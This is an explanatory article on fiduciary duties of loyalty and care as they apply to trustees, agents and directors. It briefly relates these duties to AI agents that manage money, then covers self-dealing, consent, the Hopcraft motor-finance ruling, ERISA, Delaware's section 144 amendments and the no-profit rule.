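# Fiduciary duties of loyalty and care for people and AI agents that manage others' assets

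## What a fiduciary is and how courts decide who is one

A fiduciary is someone who has undertaken to act for another person and must put that person's interests first when doing so. Trustees, company directors and solicitors are fiduciaries, as are most people who buy, sell or sign on someone else's behalf. The person they act for is called the principal or, under a trust, the beneficiary. English and American law place two main duties on a fiduciary. The duty of loyalty requires the fiduciary to act for the principal and not for themselves or a third party. The duty of care requires them to act with the skill and diligence of a reasonable or prudent person in the same position, and to use any special skills they have. Judges of the English Court of Chancery worked out much of this law as part of the body of rules called equity, and American courts adopted and developed it.

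Fiduciary rules developed around people and companies. They have become relevant to AI agents because an agent can have the same kind of power over someone's money as a trustee or broker. An AI agent is software that pursues a delegated goal by taking actions itself, such as buying, paying or trading.

A trust separates legal ownership of property from the right to benefit from it. The settlor, who sets up the trust, transfers property to a trustee, who becomes its legal owner but must manage it for the beneficiaries on the settlor's terms. For example, a grandmother who wants to provide for a six-year-old can put shares into a trust. The trustee then votes the shares, sells them if that seems wise and reinvests the money. The child receives the income and, at some later age, the capital. Outsiders can deal with the trustee much as they would with any other owner.

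In legal agency, the principal gives an agent power but keeps ownership. The agent has authority to act for the principal and to change the principal's legal position, usually by making a contract. When an auctioneer's hammer falls, for example, the owner of a painting has sold it, even if the owner is in another country and never meets the buyer. As in a trust, one person makes the decisions and another gains or loses by them.

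### The agency problem

That separation is useful because nobody has the skill or time to do everything alone, but it also creates a risk. Sitkoff (2014), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, explains all of fiduciary law in terms of what economists call the agency problem, the risk that someone with discretion that is hard to observe will use it against the interests of the person affected. Economists call anyone in that position an "agent", including trustees and directors as well as legal agents.

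A homeowner who hires an estate agent cannot foresee every offer, survey result or change in interest rates, and writing instructions for all those she can foresee would take more effort than it is worth. She could instead require the agent to get her approval for every step, but she would then lose much of what she is paying for, which is an expert's judgement as circumstances change.

So the estate agent keeps some discretion, and the homeowner cannot see how the agent uses it, a problem economists call hidden action. If the house does not sell, the agent may have made only three phone calls in two months, the asking price may be too high, or the market may have slumped, and the homeowner cannot tell which. Watching the agent more closely helps only partly, because a homeowner who does not know how to sell houses cannot easily tell good work from bad.

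Pay can bring the two interests closer without making them the same. Sitkoff borrows an example from the law-and-economics scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, in which an estate agent on a 5% commission could raise the sale price by $1,000 with another $100 worth of effort. An owner selling her own house would make the effort, but the estate agent will not, because the commission on the extra $1,000 is only $50. In general, an estate agent who keeps a share *s* of the price will make an effort worth *c* only if it raises the price by more than *c*/*s*. At 5%, $100 of effort has to raise the price by more than $2,000, so the estate agent will pass up improvements worth between $100 and $2,000 to the owner. A higher commission narrows that range, but only a commission of 100% eliminates it, which amounts to selling the house to the estate agent. Few estate agents could bear the risk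 of buying all their clients' houses, and the clients would still depend on the estate agent's honesty about what the houses were worth.

### Discretion first, scrutiny afterwards

Fiduciary law lets fiduciaries keep their discretion and act without asking the principal first. The principal can later ask a court to examine whether the action served the principal's interests, and the prospect of liability should discourage disloyal or careless decisions. The judge has to deal only with the situation that arose, whereas a contract would have had to cover every situation that might have arisen. On Sitkoff's account, the judge in effect completes the parties' contract by asking what they would have agreed to had they foreseen the situation.

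The duties have to be general to do that job. Loyalty and care are standards, which a court applies by considering all the circumstances. This makes a wrong answer less likely, but it also makes answers more expensive to reach and gives little help to a trustee who wants to know today whether a purchase is proper. Courts and legislatures have therefore added specific rules for situations that keep coming up. The strictest concern conflicts of interest. Others require a trustee to keep trust property separate and keep adequate records, and a legal agent to protect the principal's confidences. A beneficiary whose trustee kept no records can rely on the rule instead of having to prove that a prudent person would have kept some. Rules alone would be easy to game, because a dishonest fiduciary could see exactly where the gaps are, but the general duties still apply in those gaps.

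How strict a fiduciary's duties are depends on how exposed the principal is. American law generally holds the trustee of a family trust to a tighter standard than the directors of a listed company. Sitkoff's explanation is that a shareholder who distrusts the board can sell, while the beneficiary of a family trust often can neither leave nor easily replace the trustee.

One weakness of the scheme is that a principal who could not observe the fiduciary's conduct at the time may never learn enough to complain about it. Much therefore depends on whether any evidence survives, so the rule on records is probably more important than its wording suggests.

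### How courts and statutes pick out fiduciaries

Most fiduciaries have that status automatically because of their role. Trustees and company directors take on the duties of the role whether or not they promised to be loyal. The same is true of partners, solicitors and guardians, and usually of legal agents.

Courts can also find other relationships fiduciary based on their facts. In *Burdett v. Miller* (1992), a US federal appeals court accepted that investment advisers are not fiduciaries as a class, but held that the adviser in this case owed fiduciary duties because he had presented himself as expert and trustworthy and his client relied on knowledge that the client could not check. Sitkoff treats the case as an example of the agency problem arising outside the usual fiduciary categories.

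English law puts more weight on what the supposed fiduciary took on. The leading recent statement, the UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another (Res) v Close Brothers Limited (App)* (2025), requires an express or implied undertaking to act for another person to the exclusion of one's own interests. The test is objective, so people can give the undertaking without thinking about loyalty, by doing what a trustee or legal agent does. In *Soar v Ashwell* (1893), an English court held that someone who takes control of money as if he were a trustee owes a trustee's duties, even if no one appointed him. In *Lyell v Kennedy* (1889), a man who had managed land for a landowner's still unidentified heirs was held to be their fiduciary.

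The duty may also cover only part of what a person does. In *Kelly v Cooper* (1993), the Privy Council in London allowed an estate agent to act for owners selling competing properties, and to keep each owner's information from the other, because estate agents ordinarily act for many sellers at once.

Legislatures sometimes define who is a fiduciary without reference to undertakings. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs pension and other benefit plans that American employers and unions set up. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1002. Definitions*, a person is a fiduciary "to the extent" that he or she has discretion over the plan's management or administration, exercises any authority or control over its assets, or gives investment advice on them for pay. The D.C. Circuit (2006), a federal appeals court, read the part about control as describing two classes of people,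 and the word "discretionary" appears only in the description of the class concerned with management. On that wording, control over a plan's money can be enough without any wider discretion.

The phrase "to the extent" also limits fiduciary status. Under a Labor Department regulation, a fiduciary of one part of a plan does not become a fiduciary for assets that he or she neither controls nor advises on for a fee. The functional test supplements the older methods, because the U.S. Code also requires each plan to name a fiduciary in writing and, with some exceptions, to have trustees hold its assets.

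### The car dealers in Hopcraft

*Hopcraft* combined three customers' claims over four used cars. In each deal, the customer chose a car and needed credit to get it. The dealer collected the customer's financial details and presented one offer from a lender on its panel. When the customer accepted, the dealer sold the car to the lender, the lender supplied it to the customer on hire purchase, and the lender paid the dealer a commission.

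| Customer and car | Credit | Commission | Share of credit | What the papers disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopcraft, Fiat 500 (2014) | £8,280 | £183.26 | 2.2% | Nothing |
| Wrench, Audi TT (2015) | £5,995 | £179.85 | 3.0% | A clause in the lender's terms that commission "may be payable" |
| Wrench, BMW 3 series (2017) | £8,750 | £408.98 | 4.7% | The same clause |
| Johnson, Suzuki Swift (2017) | £6,399 | £1,650.95 | 25.8% | The same clause, and a similar line in a document from the dealer |

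In the BMW deal, the dealer could set the interest rate between 3.25% and 8.25%, and earned more for setting it above the minimum. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates consumer credit in the UK, banned such commissions from 2021. If the dealers were fiduciaries, they could not keep any commission without the customers' informed consent, and the lenders who paid it might also be liable.

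In October 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled for the customers in *Johnson v Firstrand Bank Ltd (t/a Motonovo Finance)* (2024). It treated each dealer as doing two jobs, selling a car and brokering credit. As brokers, the dealers had to find a suitable and competitive offer. Their customers were on fairly low incomes, had no contact with the lenders, and handed over their financial details expecting the dealer to look after them. They could not have the car without the credit, which in the judges' view made them more vulnerable than someone who could have paid cash. The judges saw no conflict between the two jobs, because dealer and customer had agreed the price before the dealer approached a lender, and from then on both wanted affordable finance. A dealer who did not want the duty could have told the customer plainly that it was free to put its own interests first.

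The UK Supreme Court reversed that decision in August 2025. It treated the sale and the finance as parts of one negotiation, not as two separate jobs as the Court of Appeal had. If the finance terms did not suit, the customer might walk away or the dealer might have to cut the price, so the dealer kept its interest as a seller until everyone had signed. Finding credit was a side service to the sale, like sourcing a roof rack. The dealers were not the customers' legal agents, since they had no authority to commit a customer to a loan. In three of the deals, the dealer had offered to find the best or most suitable finance. Such an offer may make a dealer liable in contract, or for misrepresentation if it is dishonest, without being a promise to set aside the dealer's own interests.

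The justices thought the Court of Appeal had mistaken an effect for a cause when it considered trust and vulnerability. People are typically vulnerable to a fiduciary because the fiduciary has undertaken to be loyal and they rely on that undertaking. Their vulnerability does not create the undertaking, and neither does their trust. For example, a diner may well trust a wine waiter's recommendation even though the waiter works for the restaurant.

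Some specialists disliked the court's reasoning. Peter Watts, of the University of Auckland, counted thirteen uses of the phrase "single-minded loyalty" and five references to the wine waiter, and objected to how heavily the court relied on them. A contributor to a law scholars' mailing list agreed with the result but thought that calling the relationship "arm's length" assumed the conclusion, because a relationship with a fiduciary duty is by definition not at arm's length. The contributor also observed that professional fiduciaries, too, work for their fees.

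The point about fees seems the weaker of the two. A solicitor's client knows about the fee and agrees to it, whereas the dealer was the other party to the bargain the customer was trying to make. The circularity objection is harder to dismiss, though the court did base its classification on facts, chiefly that any onlooker could see the dealer was there to sell a car. The decision leaves marginal cases open. The justices distinguished the dealers from brokers who arrange credit as a separate service, and they accepted that the outcome might differ where only someone who puts personal interests aside could sensibly do the job. The ruling therefore offers little reassurance to an independent broker with nothing else to sell.

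Mr Johnson still won, on a ground unrelated to loyalty. Section 140A of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 lets a court reopen a credit agreement if the relationship between lender and borrower is unfair, and once the borrower alleges unfairness the lender has to disprove it. Failure to disclose a commission does not necessarily make the relationship unfair, but this commission was 55% of the total charge for credit. The dealer had also given Mr Johnson a document that listed 22 lenders and promised the product that best met his needs, although the dealer had contracted to offer all its business first to FirstRand, the lender he ended up with. Mr Johnson had not read any of the papers, but the UK Supreme Court gave that limited weight because he was commercially unsophisticated and the relevant clause was one of many. It awarded him the £1,650.95 with interest. After the ruling, the Financial Conduct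 Authority announced plans to set up a redress scheme for other customers, according to the law firm RPC's *The Supreme Court puts the brakes on motor finance claims* (2025).

### Where the duty comes from

A disagreement about the basis of the duty underlies these decisions. Easterbrook and Fischel treat loyalty as an implied contract term that the parties would have agreed to if bargaining cost nothing. But the parties to a trust cannot drop whatever terms they like, as parties to a contract usually can. In *McNeil v. McNeil* (2002), for example, the Delaware Supreme Court reviewed trustees' decisions despite a clause barring any court from reviewing them. Sitkoff, who works in the same economic tradition, answers that mandatory terms protect principals who would not knowingly give them up. He adds that they show outsiders what kind of relationship it is, since someone who could use the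 property on a whim would simply be its owner.

James Edelman, an Australian judge and scholar, derives the duty from the fiduciary's own undertaking, and *Hopcraft* comes close to that view. His account explains the car dealers well. It fits the self-appointed trustee less well, because he may have promised nobody anything, and a court has to say that equity treats him as if he had. Paul Miller, a legal theorist, argues instead that a fiduciary holds discretionary power over another person's interests, and that loyalty is a condition of holding it. ERISA's definition fits Miller's account best, because it attaches the duties to control and does not require a promise. But in *Galambos v Perez* (2009) the Supreme Court of Canada rejected the argument that power over a dependent person is enough to make someone a fiduciary without an undertaking of loyalty, and the UK Supreme Court adopted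 the same position in *Hopcraft*.

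## The ban on self-dealing and conflicts of interest, and how consent lifts it

The strictest part of a fiduciary's duty of loyalty is the no-conflict rule. A fiduciary may not act where a personal interest, or a duty to someone else, may conflict with the duty to the principal. The clearest breach is self-dealing, in which the fiduciary is on both sides of a transaction. For example, a trustee who buys a house from the trust should get the highest price as seller but wants to pay the lowest as buyer.

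The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, gave the rule its classic form in *Aberdeen Railway Co v Blaikie Brothers* (1854). The railway company had agreed to buy iron chairs, the brackets that hold rails to the sleepers, from Blaikie Brothers, a partnership whose managing partner, Thomas Blaikie, was also the railway's chairman. When the railway refused to take the rest of the chairs, the partnership sued and eventually lost. Lord Cranworth held that a director may not make a contract in which he has an interest that "possibly may conflict" with the company's, and that nobody could defend such a contract as fair. The rule applied even though Blaikie was only one of several directors, because the company was entitled to his help in getting the chairs as cheaply as possible, and he could not give it while his own partnership was selling them.

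### How a court applies the rule

A court first looks for the fiduciary's interest, which may be indirect. Section 802 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute of 2000 that most American states have adopted in some form, covers purchases on the trustee's own account. It also covers dealings with the trustee's spouse, close relatives, lawyer or agent, or with a company in which the trustee has a significant stake. A payment from an outsider can create an interest too. Langbein (2005), in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*, cites the example of a trustee who is also an insurance agent and earns a commission by insuring the trust's property. The trustee has to hand over the commission, because the prospect of keeping it would be a reason to choose that insurer even if another were better for the trust.

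The court then asks whether the interest may conflict with the duty, even if it has done no harm. English judges often use Lord Upjohn's test from *Boardman v Phipps* (1967), which is whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would see a "real sensible possibility of conflict". This excludes far-fetched possibilities. Under the Uniform Trust Code, when trustees buy trust property for themselves, the conflict is conclusively presumed, so they cannot dispute it. If the buyer is a relative or an associate, the trustee may try to prove that the conflict did not affect the deal, and the Code's official comment suggests that this will often depend on whether the price was fair.

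If there is a conflict and no excuse applies, the transaction is voidable, which means it stands unless a beneficiary chooses to undo it. The trustee cannot undo it. American lawyers call this the "no further inquiry" rule because the judge does not ask whether the trustee was honest or paid a proper price. An Ohio court explained in 1875 that judges set such deals aside "not because there is fraud, but because there may be fraud".

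The beneficiary's choice can be valuable. Suppose a trustee buys trust land for its full market value of $400,000. If the land is worth $500,000 three years later, the beneficiaries can return the price, with adjustments for such things as rent and interest, and take the land back. If it has fallen to $300,000, they can let the sale stand. The trustee bears the whole risk of a fall but can't count on keeping any gain, which is a good reason not to buy even at a fair price.

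If the property has already gone to an innocent buyer, a court may award a share of the profit instead. In the New Jersey case *Hartman v. Hartle* (1923), executors sold a farm at public auction for $3,900 to a man buying it for one executor's wife, who soon resold it for $5,500. The court could not fairly take the farm from its new owner, so it awarded the daughter who had complained one-fifth of the profit. A separate rule on unauthorised profits may also require fiduciaries to give up gains they made without any conflicted sale.

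English law is less strict when a trustee buys a beneficiary's interest in the trust than when the trustee buys the trust property itself. In *Tito v Waddell (No 2)* (1977), the judge, Sir Robert Megarry, distinguished the "fair-dealing rule" for the first case from the "self-dealing rule" for the second. Under the fair-dealing rule, the sale stands if the trustee proves that it was fair and honest and that the beneficiary knew everything relevant. This rule is milder because the beneficiary can refuse to sell, whereas there may be nobody independent to refuse a sale of trust property.

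### Acting for two principals

A fiduciary with nothing personal to gain can still have a conflict if two principals want different things. The leading English account is Lord Justice Millett's in *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996), a case about a solicitor who acted for both a house buyer and the mortgage lender. Someone who acts for two principals with potentially opposed interests needs the informed consent of both, and must then serve each as loyally as if the other did not exist. If the two duties actually conflict and make this impossible, the fiduciary will usually have to stop acting for at least one principal, and preferably both.

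*Hilton v Barker Booth & Eastwood* (2005) shows why a fiduciary needs consent before acting for clients whose interests conflict. A firm of solicitors acted for both a property developer and the man who had agreed to buy the development. The firm knew of the buyer's criminal convictions and earlier bankruptcy, and it had lent him money for the deposit. It told the developer none of this, and he suffered heavy losses when the buyer failed to complete. The firm argued that it owed the buyer confidentiality, but the House of Lords held it liable because a solicitor who takes on two incompatible duties cannot use one to excuse breaching the other. The estate agent in *Kelly v Cooper* could withhold another client's confidential information only because clients expect an estate agent to act for competing sellers.

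American law takes a similar approach to legal agents. Someone who acts for both sides of a deal must tell each side so, disclose the facts that would reasonably affect its judgement, and treat both fairly. The Uniform Trust Code is more lenient, allowing a trustee to make a deal between two trusts that he or she manages if it is fair to the beneficiaries. This is easier to justify than letting trustees buy trust property for themselves, because a trustee usually gains nothing by favouring one trust over the other. A trustee does have a reason to favour one trust if it pays higher fees.

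The most common conflict of this kind in America may be in employee benefit plans, since ERISA lets an employer appoint its own executives as plan fiduciaries. In *Donovan v. Bierwirth* (1982), the trustees of a pension plan at Grumman, an aircraft manufacturer, were Grumman executives. When another company made a hostile bid for Grumman, they refused to sell the plan's Grumman shares and bought over a million more. A federal appeals court accepted that such trustees may make a decision that also benefits their employer, but only "after careful and impartial investigation" and considering only the members' interests. The court thought that these trustees had probably not met that standard. They should at least have taken independent legal advice, and perhaps have stepped aside during the bid.

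### Consent and permission

The principal can lift the no-conflict rule by consenting. Sitkoff argues that much of the rule's purpose is to give fiduciaries a reason to explain a conflict to the principal and ask for permission, because they cannot safely go ahead in secret.

Consent must be informed. Under American trust law, trustees must disclose every material fact they know or should know, and a fact is material if it would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. For the sale of a house, that would include who the real buyer is, what the trustee stands to gain, any valuation the trustee has seen, and other offers. The beneficiary must also understand that he or she has a right to object. English law also requires more than a hint. In *Dunne v English* (1874), two men agreed to buy a mine and share the profit on its resale. One let the other know that he had some interest in the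 resale, but not what it was, and he had to share his secret profit. An English fiduciary who relies on consent must prove that the principal knew the facts and agreed.

Even after full disclosure, a trustee with an adverse interest must offer terms that are objectively fair and reasonable. Sitkoff counts this requirement among the mandatory rules, which the parties cannot drop.

Consent is much easier to get in legal agency than in a trust. An agent usually has one principal, who is alive and can change the instructions. As Langbein points out, a trustee generally cannot go back to the person who set up the trust, who is often dead. The beneficiaries may include small children and people not yet born, and one adult's consent does not bind the others. The Uniform Trust Code lets a parent consent for a child in some circumstances, if the parent's and child's interests do not conflict.

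The settlor can also give permission in advance. Courts infer this permission if the settlor knowingly chose a trustee with a conflict, such as a son who already runs the family company that the trust will own. English trust deeds often name several trustees and let those without a conflict approve a transaction with a conflicted trustee after full disclosure.

A clause that permits a conflict differs from an exoneration clause, which excuses the trustee from liability for a breach. American courts accept many excuses for self-dealing besides exoneration, so Baron's *Self Dealing Trustees and the Exoneration Clause* (1998) overstates its importance in treating it as perhaps the only way to rescue a transaction that a beneficiary could otherwise set aside. No exoneration clause, however broad, protects a trustee who acts in bad faith or with indifference to the beneficiaries' interests.

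### Court approval and statutory exemptions

A trustee who cannot get consent from everyone can ask a court for permission before going ahead. The court notifies the beneficiaries, appoints someone to represent any who are children or unborn, and hears evidence about the proposed deal. It approves the deal only if it thinks the deal is in the beneficiaries' best interest. The trustee therefore has to justify the price and terms, which would have been irrelevant if the trustee had already bought without permission.

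Going to court is public, slow and expensive. An offer for a building may expire before the hearing, and for a small transaction the lawyers' fees may exceed the gain. Some trustees also get bad advice. Lawyers for the executors of the painter Mark Rothko's estate, the defendants in the best-known American loyalty case, wrongly told their clients that a court would not consider such a request.

American legislatures have exempted some common conflicts from the ban altogether. Many states now allow a bank that serves as trustee to keep the trust's cash in its own accounts and to invest trust money in mutual funds that it manages for a fee. Without an exemption, the bank would have to deposit the cash with a competitor. Trustees may also charge for their work, although every fee takes money from the beneficiary and gives it to the trustee. English courts long refused trustees any payment unless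 the trust deed provided for it.

These exemptions remove the automatic ban but leave the duty of loyalty in place. A bank still breaches its duty if it deposits trust money with itself while it is close to failing, or keeps the trust in its own mutual fund when similar funds are persistently cheaper and better. Langbein cites class actions over banks that moved trust accounts into their own funds. Such litigation cost First Union $23 million.

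### Who has to prove an exemption under ERISA

ERISA combines an unusually wide prohibition with a long list of exemptions. One part of the prohibition covers ordinary self-dealing. Fiduciaries may not use plan assets in their own interest, act for someone whose interests are adverse to the plan's, or take payments from people who do business with the plan. The other part bars fiduciaries from causing the plan to trade with, lend to or buy services from a "party in interest", a term that includes the employer and any company that provides services to the plan. Read literally, this would stop a pension plan from paying the company that keeps its records, so a separate section allows reasonable contracts for necessary services if the plan pays no more than reasonable compensation.

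In *Cunningham v. Cornell University* (2025), the US Supreme Court decided which side has to raise that exemption. Current and former Cornell employees claimed that the university's two retirement plans had paid too much to their record-keepers, the financial companies TIAA and Fidelity. A federal appeals court had dismissed the claim about prohibited transactions because the employees had not alleged enough facts to show that the services were unnecessary or the fees unreasonable. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. At the start of a case, employees need only allege that the fiduciary caused the plan to buy services from a party in interest, with the knowledge that the statute requires. The exemptions are defences that the fiduciary has to plead and prove, because Congress put them in a separate section and there are so many that employees could hardly be expected to rule out each one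 in advance.

Cornell objected that every plan pays somebody to keep its records, so almost any plan could now face a lawsuit. Even a weak case can be worth settling once it reaches discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions. The justices took this concern seriously, but noted that a trial judge can order the employees to answer a claimed exemption with specific facts, limit discovery, dismiss claims by people who suffered no loss, and penalise lawyers who bring baseless cases. Justice Alito, joined by two other justices, agreed with the result but doubted that these tools would be enough.

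The ruling helps people who cannot see how a fee was set, because the fiduciary has the contracts and any competing bids. But it is less strict than the old trust rule, because the fiduciary wins by showing that the services were necessary and the price was reasonable.

### Should a court look at the price?

Langbein, a legal historian at Yale, would let every trustee make that kind of defence. He would still presume that a conflicted transaction was a breach of duty, but the trustee could rebut the presumption by proving that it was "prudently undertaken in the best interest of the beneficiaries". The court would ask what a prudent trustee in the same position would have thought at the time, so the trustee's own belief would not be enough. If the trustee could sensibly have sought court approval but didn't, Langbein would make the trustee pay the reasonable legal costs of a beneficiary who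 challenged the deal, to discourage trustees from skipping approval.

Langbein argues that judges made the rule absolute because they were bad at finding facts. In the English Court of Chancery around 1800, witnesses answered written questions that lawyers had drafted in advance, and nobody cross-examined them in court. Lord Eldon admitted in 1803 that in most cases no court could discover whether such a purchase had been honest. Langbein calls the old rule "Bleak House law", after the Dickens novel about a long-running Chancery case. Modern courts can demand documents and question the trustee under oath. Trustees now keep better records and have to disclose more, and judges resolve doubts against a trustee whose records are poor.

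He also argues that the rule prevents transactions that would help beneficiaries. If a trust has to sell a Monet and puts it up for auction at Sotheby's, the trustee cannot safely bid, even though a winning bid would by definition give the trust more than anyone else was offering. His two best examples are real cases:

- In *In re Kilmer's Will* (1946), New York executors had an offer for a commercial property at more than its appraised value. One executor, Ely, thought that the retailer Woolworth would pay more. The others agreed to wait only if Ely promised to buy the property himself at the price already offered should both buyers fall through. Both did, and Ely had to buy it. Years later the court let beneficiaries cancel the sale, although the judge had no doubt that everyone had acted honestly and the price had been fair.
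- In *In re Will of Gleeson* (1955), a landowner in Illinois died fifteen days before the planting season. Her trustee, who had farmed the land as her tenant for two years, renewed the lease to himself for another year because it was hard to find a good tenant so quickly. The court made him give the trust his profit on the crop, even though the trust had lost nothing.

Melanie Leslie, a law professor at Cardozo, replied in the William & Mary Law Review (2005) with *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule*. She argued that beneficiaries are often badly placed to monitor a trustee and that no market does it for them. A clear ban discourages disloyalty without requiring them to pay for a trial about value, and a trustee with a good deal can still ask the beneficiaries or a court for approval. Leslie also cited reported decisions in which judges had not enforced the rule against amateur trustees,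 which suggests that it is less harsh in practice than on paper. Langbein sees such leniency as a fault, because judges achieve it by reading permission into trust deeds whose wording hardly supports it.

Each side is partly right about how hard self-dealing is to detect. Neither version of the rule helps a beneficiary who never learns of the sale. Once she does, the absolute rule lets her win by proving that her trustee was both seller and buyer. Under the proposed defence, the trustee would have to prove the rest, so missing documents would not defeat her claim. Undocumented knowledge is a harder problem. A trustee may know that there is oil under a field, or that the council is about to allow building on it. An independent valuation will not reveal this if the valuer does not know it either, and honest and dishonest trustees will both testify that they knew nothing. Langbein thinks that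 the burden of disproving such knowledge would deter most dishonest buyers. It might, but it would also deter honest ones. The risk is greatest for assets with no public price, such as land and family businesses, which by Langbein's own account are the subject of most loyalty disputes.

The absolute rule prevents good transactions only if consent and court approval are impractical. They may be in cases like *Kilmer* and *Gleeson*, although the Illinois judges thought that the farmer could simply have chosen between being tenant and being trustee. A handful of reported cases cannot show how many useful deals trustees avoid. Langbein also expects that, under his reform, professional trustees would keep asking courts for approval, because they would not want to risk a later judge disagreeing with them. The reform would then mainly help amateurs who did not know the rule, which is a real but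 modest benefit to set against making every self-dealing purchase open to argument. The argument for allowing the defence is strongest for things sold in a genuinely open market, such as the Monet, and for emergencies.

Scholars also disagree about how large a change this would be. Langbein calls it "quite a modest fix". *Fiduciary Law and Equity* argues that equity's rules and remedies for trustees are built around deterrence, so softening the standard would change the structure of the law.

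American law has already moved toward his view for some legal agents. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act covers people who manage property for someone who no longer can. These agents are typically spouses or children who also expect to inherit. Under section 114(d), agents who act with care, competence and diligence for the principal's best interest are not liable merely because they also benefit. A critic on JD Supra, a website for lawyers' articles, complained that people who want to weaken the fiduciary principle were "scoring some direct hits" in agency law.

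### The corporate alternative

Company law has moved further from *Aberdeen*, itself a company case, than trust law has. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, a director with an interest in a proposed contract with the company must generally declare that interest to the other directors. Shareholders must also approve the deal if a director is buying a substantial asset from the company or selling one to it. American corporate law once let a company cancel any contract with one of its directors, but now relies on disclosure, approval by directors without a conflict, and a test of fairness.

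Langbein offers this as evidence that courts can manage without an absolute ban. He also explains that companies are an easier case because a board usually has several members, so someone other than the conflicted director can decide, whereas many American trusts have a single trustee. Shareholders in a listed company can also sell their shares. But he cites a warning from Melvin Eisenberg, a scholar of corporate law, that directors are unlikely to be as wary of a colleague as they would be of a stranger.

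The problem is greater if the conflict involves a controlling shareholder, who can usually choose the board. Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts had become stricter about such conflicts. In *In re Match Group* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a controlling shareholder who receives a special benefit from a deal can avoid a full review of its fairness only if both a committee of independent directors and the minority shareholders approve it. With only one approval, the court would still examine the price and the process, but the burden of proof would shift to the shareholder who was suing. Klehr's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) lists the case among the decisions that had caused uncertainty for companies. Some companies were considering reincorporating in another state, and many people saw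 the new law that followed in March 2025 as an attempt to win them back, according to the law firm Cooley.

SB21 amended section 144 of Delaware's corporation statute to create a safe harbour for conflicted deals. *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors*, by Bookout, Micheletti and colleagues, sets out what the safe harbour requires of a controlling shareholder. Either an informed committee that includes at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the deal in good faith, or a majority of fully informed and disinterested minority shareholders must vote for it. Only a deal that takes the company private needs both. If the conditions are met, a court cannot block the deal or award damages for breach of fiduciary duty against the directors, officers or controlling shareholder. A deal outside the safe harbour can still survive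 if it is fair to the company and its shareholders.

The amendment also affects who counts as conflicted. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) explains that a director is presumed to be disinterested if the board has found the director independent under stock exchange rules. A shareholder can rebut this presumption only with substantial and specific facts. To count as a controlling shareholder under the statute, someone who has less than half of the votes and no right to choose most of the board now generally needs at least a third of the votes and real managerial power. Before the amendment, judges could find control with a smaller holding.

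*Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* tested the amendment. Clearway Energy, Inc., a listed company, had bought an interest in an Idaho wind project from its majority shareholder for $117 million. A minority shareholder sued on the company's behalf, claiming it had overpaid. He argued that the amendment breached Delaware's constitution by taking away powers guaranteed to the Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, and by applying to past deals, which destroyed a claim he already had. The amendment exempted only cases pending by 17 February 2025, the day legislators introduced the bill.

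The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026. Cooley explains that the judges saw the Court of Chancery as still hearing these claims, but under a different standard. In the earlier case the shareholder mainly relied on, legislators had moved a whole class of disputes to another court. The judges thought it "highly questionable" that he had a protected right to the old standard. Even if he had one, the legislature needed only a reasonable link between the law and a legitimate aim. Debevoise notes that the judges also compared the amendment with an older provision that lets companies shield directors from damages for carelessness.

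Neff, Gerber and colleagues report in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments* that opponents had called the legislation contrary to Delaware law as well as unconstitutional. The ruling settles the constitutional question but not the policy objection that a majority shareholder can often choose the directors who will judge its deal. A director can meet the stock exchange's independence tests and still want to keep a well-paid seat. Under *Match*, a vote of the minority shareholders was a check on that, but a controlling shareholder can now do without the vote unless it is taking the company private. But the committee must still act in good faith and with full information, and a shareholder can sue if it does not.

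Both *Aberdeen* and the new section 144 keep judges from ruling on the price. The railway could escape its contract even if the chairs were cheap, because its chairman had an interest in the seller. By contrast, shareholders of a Delaware company may have no remedy even if the company overpaid, as long as the right people knew the facts and approved the deal in good faith. In Delaware, the parties are therefore likely to argue about whether the approving directors were really independent and what they had been told, rather than about what the asset was worth.

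## The duty to hand over unauthorised profits

The no-conflict rule lets a principal undo a deal affected by a conflict of interest, but that is little help if the fiduciary made money by dealing with an outsider. When a director takes for himself a contract that his company was pursuing, the company has no deal of its own to cancel. The no-profit rule covers such cases by requiring fiduciaries to hand over any unauthorised gain they make from their position, even if they acted honestly and the principal lost nothing.

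In England, a principal who claims a fiduciary's profit must show a gain and a sufficient link between that gain and the fiduciary's position. The fiduciary can then keep the gain only if the principal gave informed consent. A principal who merely knew about the profit has not consented to the fiduciary keeping it.

Many disputes are about the link between the profit and the fiduciary's role. Lord Briggs, who gave the leading judgment in the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd* (2025), illustrated it with two company directors who bet on horses. A director of a car manufacturer may keep his winnings, but a director of a racing stable may not if he bets using what he learned at work. In *Shallcross v Oldham* (1862), a ship's captain could not find a customer who would pay a suitable rate for cargo space, so he bought coal, paid the shipowner to carry it and sold it at the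 destination. The court still gave the profit to the owner, because the captain had used the owner's ship to make it.

The duty can continue after a fiduciary leaves the role. A former director may set up a competing business and use the general skill and experience gained at the company, but must still account for profits from information or opportunities that came through the old position.

### Honest fiduciaries who had to pay

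In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held a lease of the profits of a market for a child. Before the lease expired, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused because a child could not be bound by a promise to pay the rent, and a lease of market profits gave him no goods to seize if the rent went unpaid. The trustee then took a new lease for himself. Lord King ordered him to transfer it to the child and pay over the profits he had made from it, though he did not accuse him of fraud. Lord King conceded that it might seem hard that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But if trustees could take leases that landlords would not renew for the trust, they would have a reason not to try hard to renew them.

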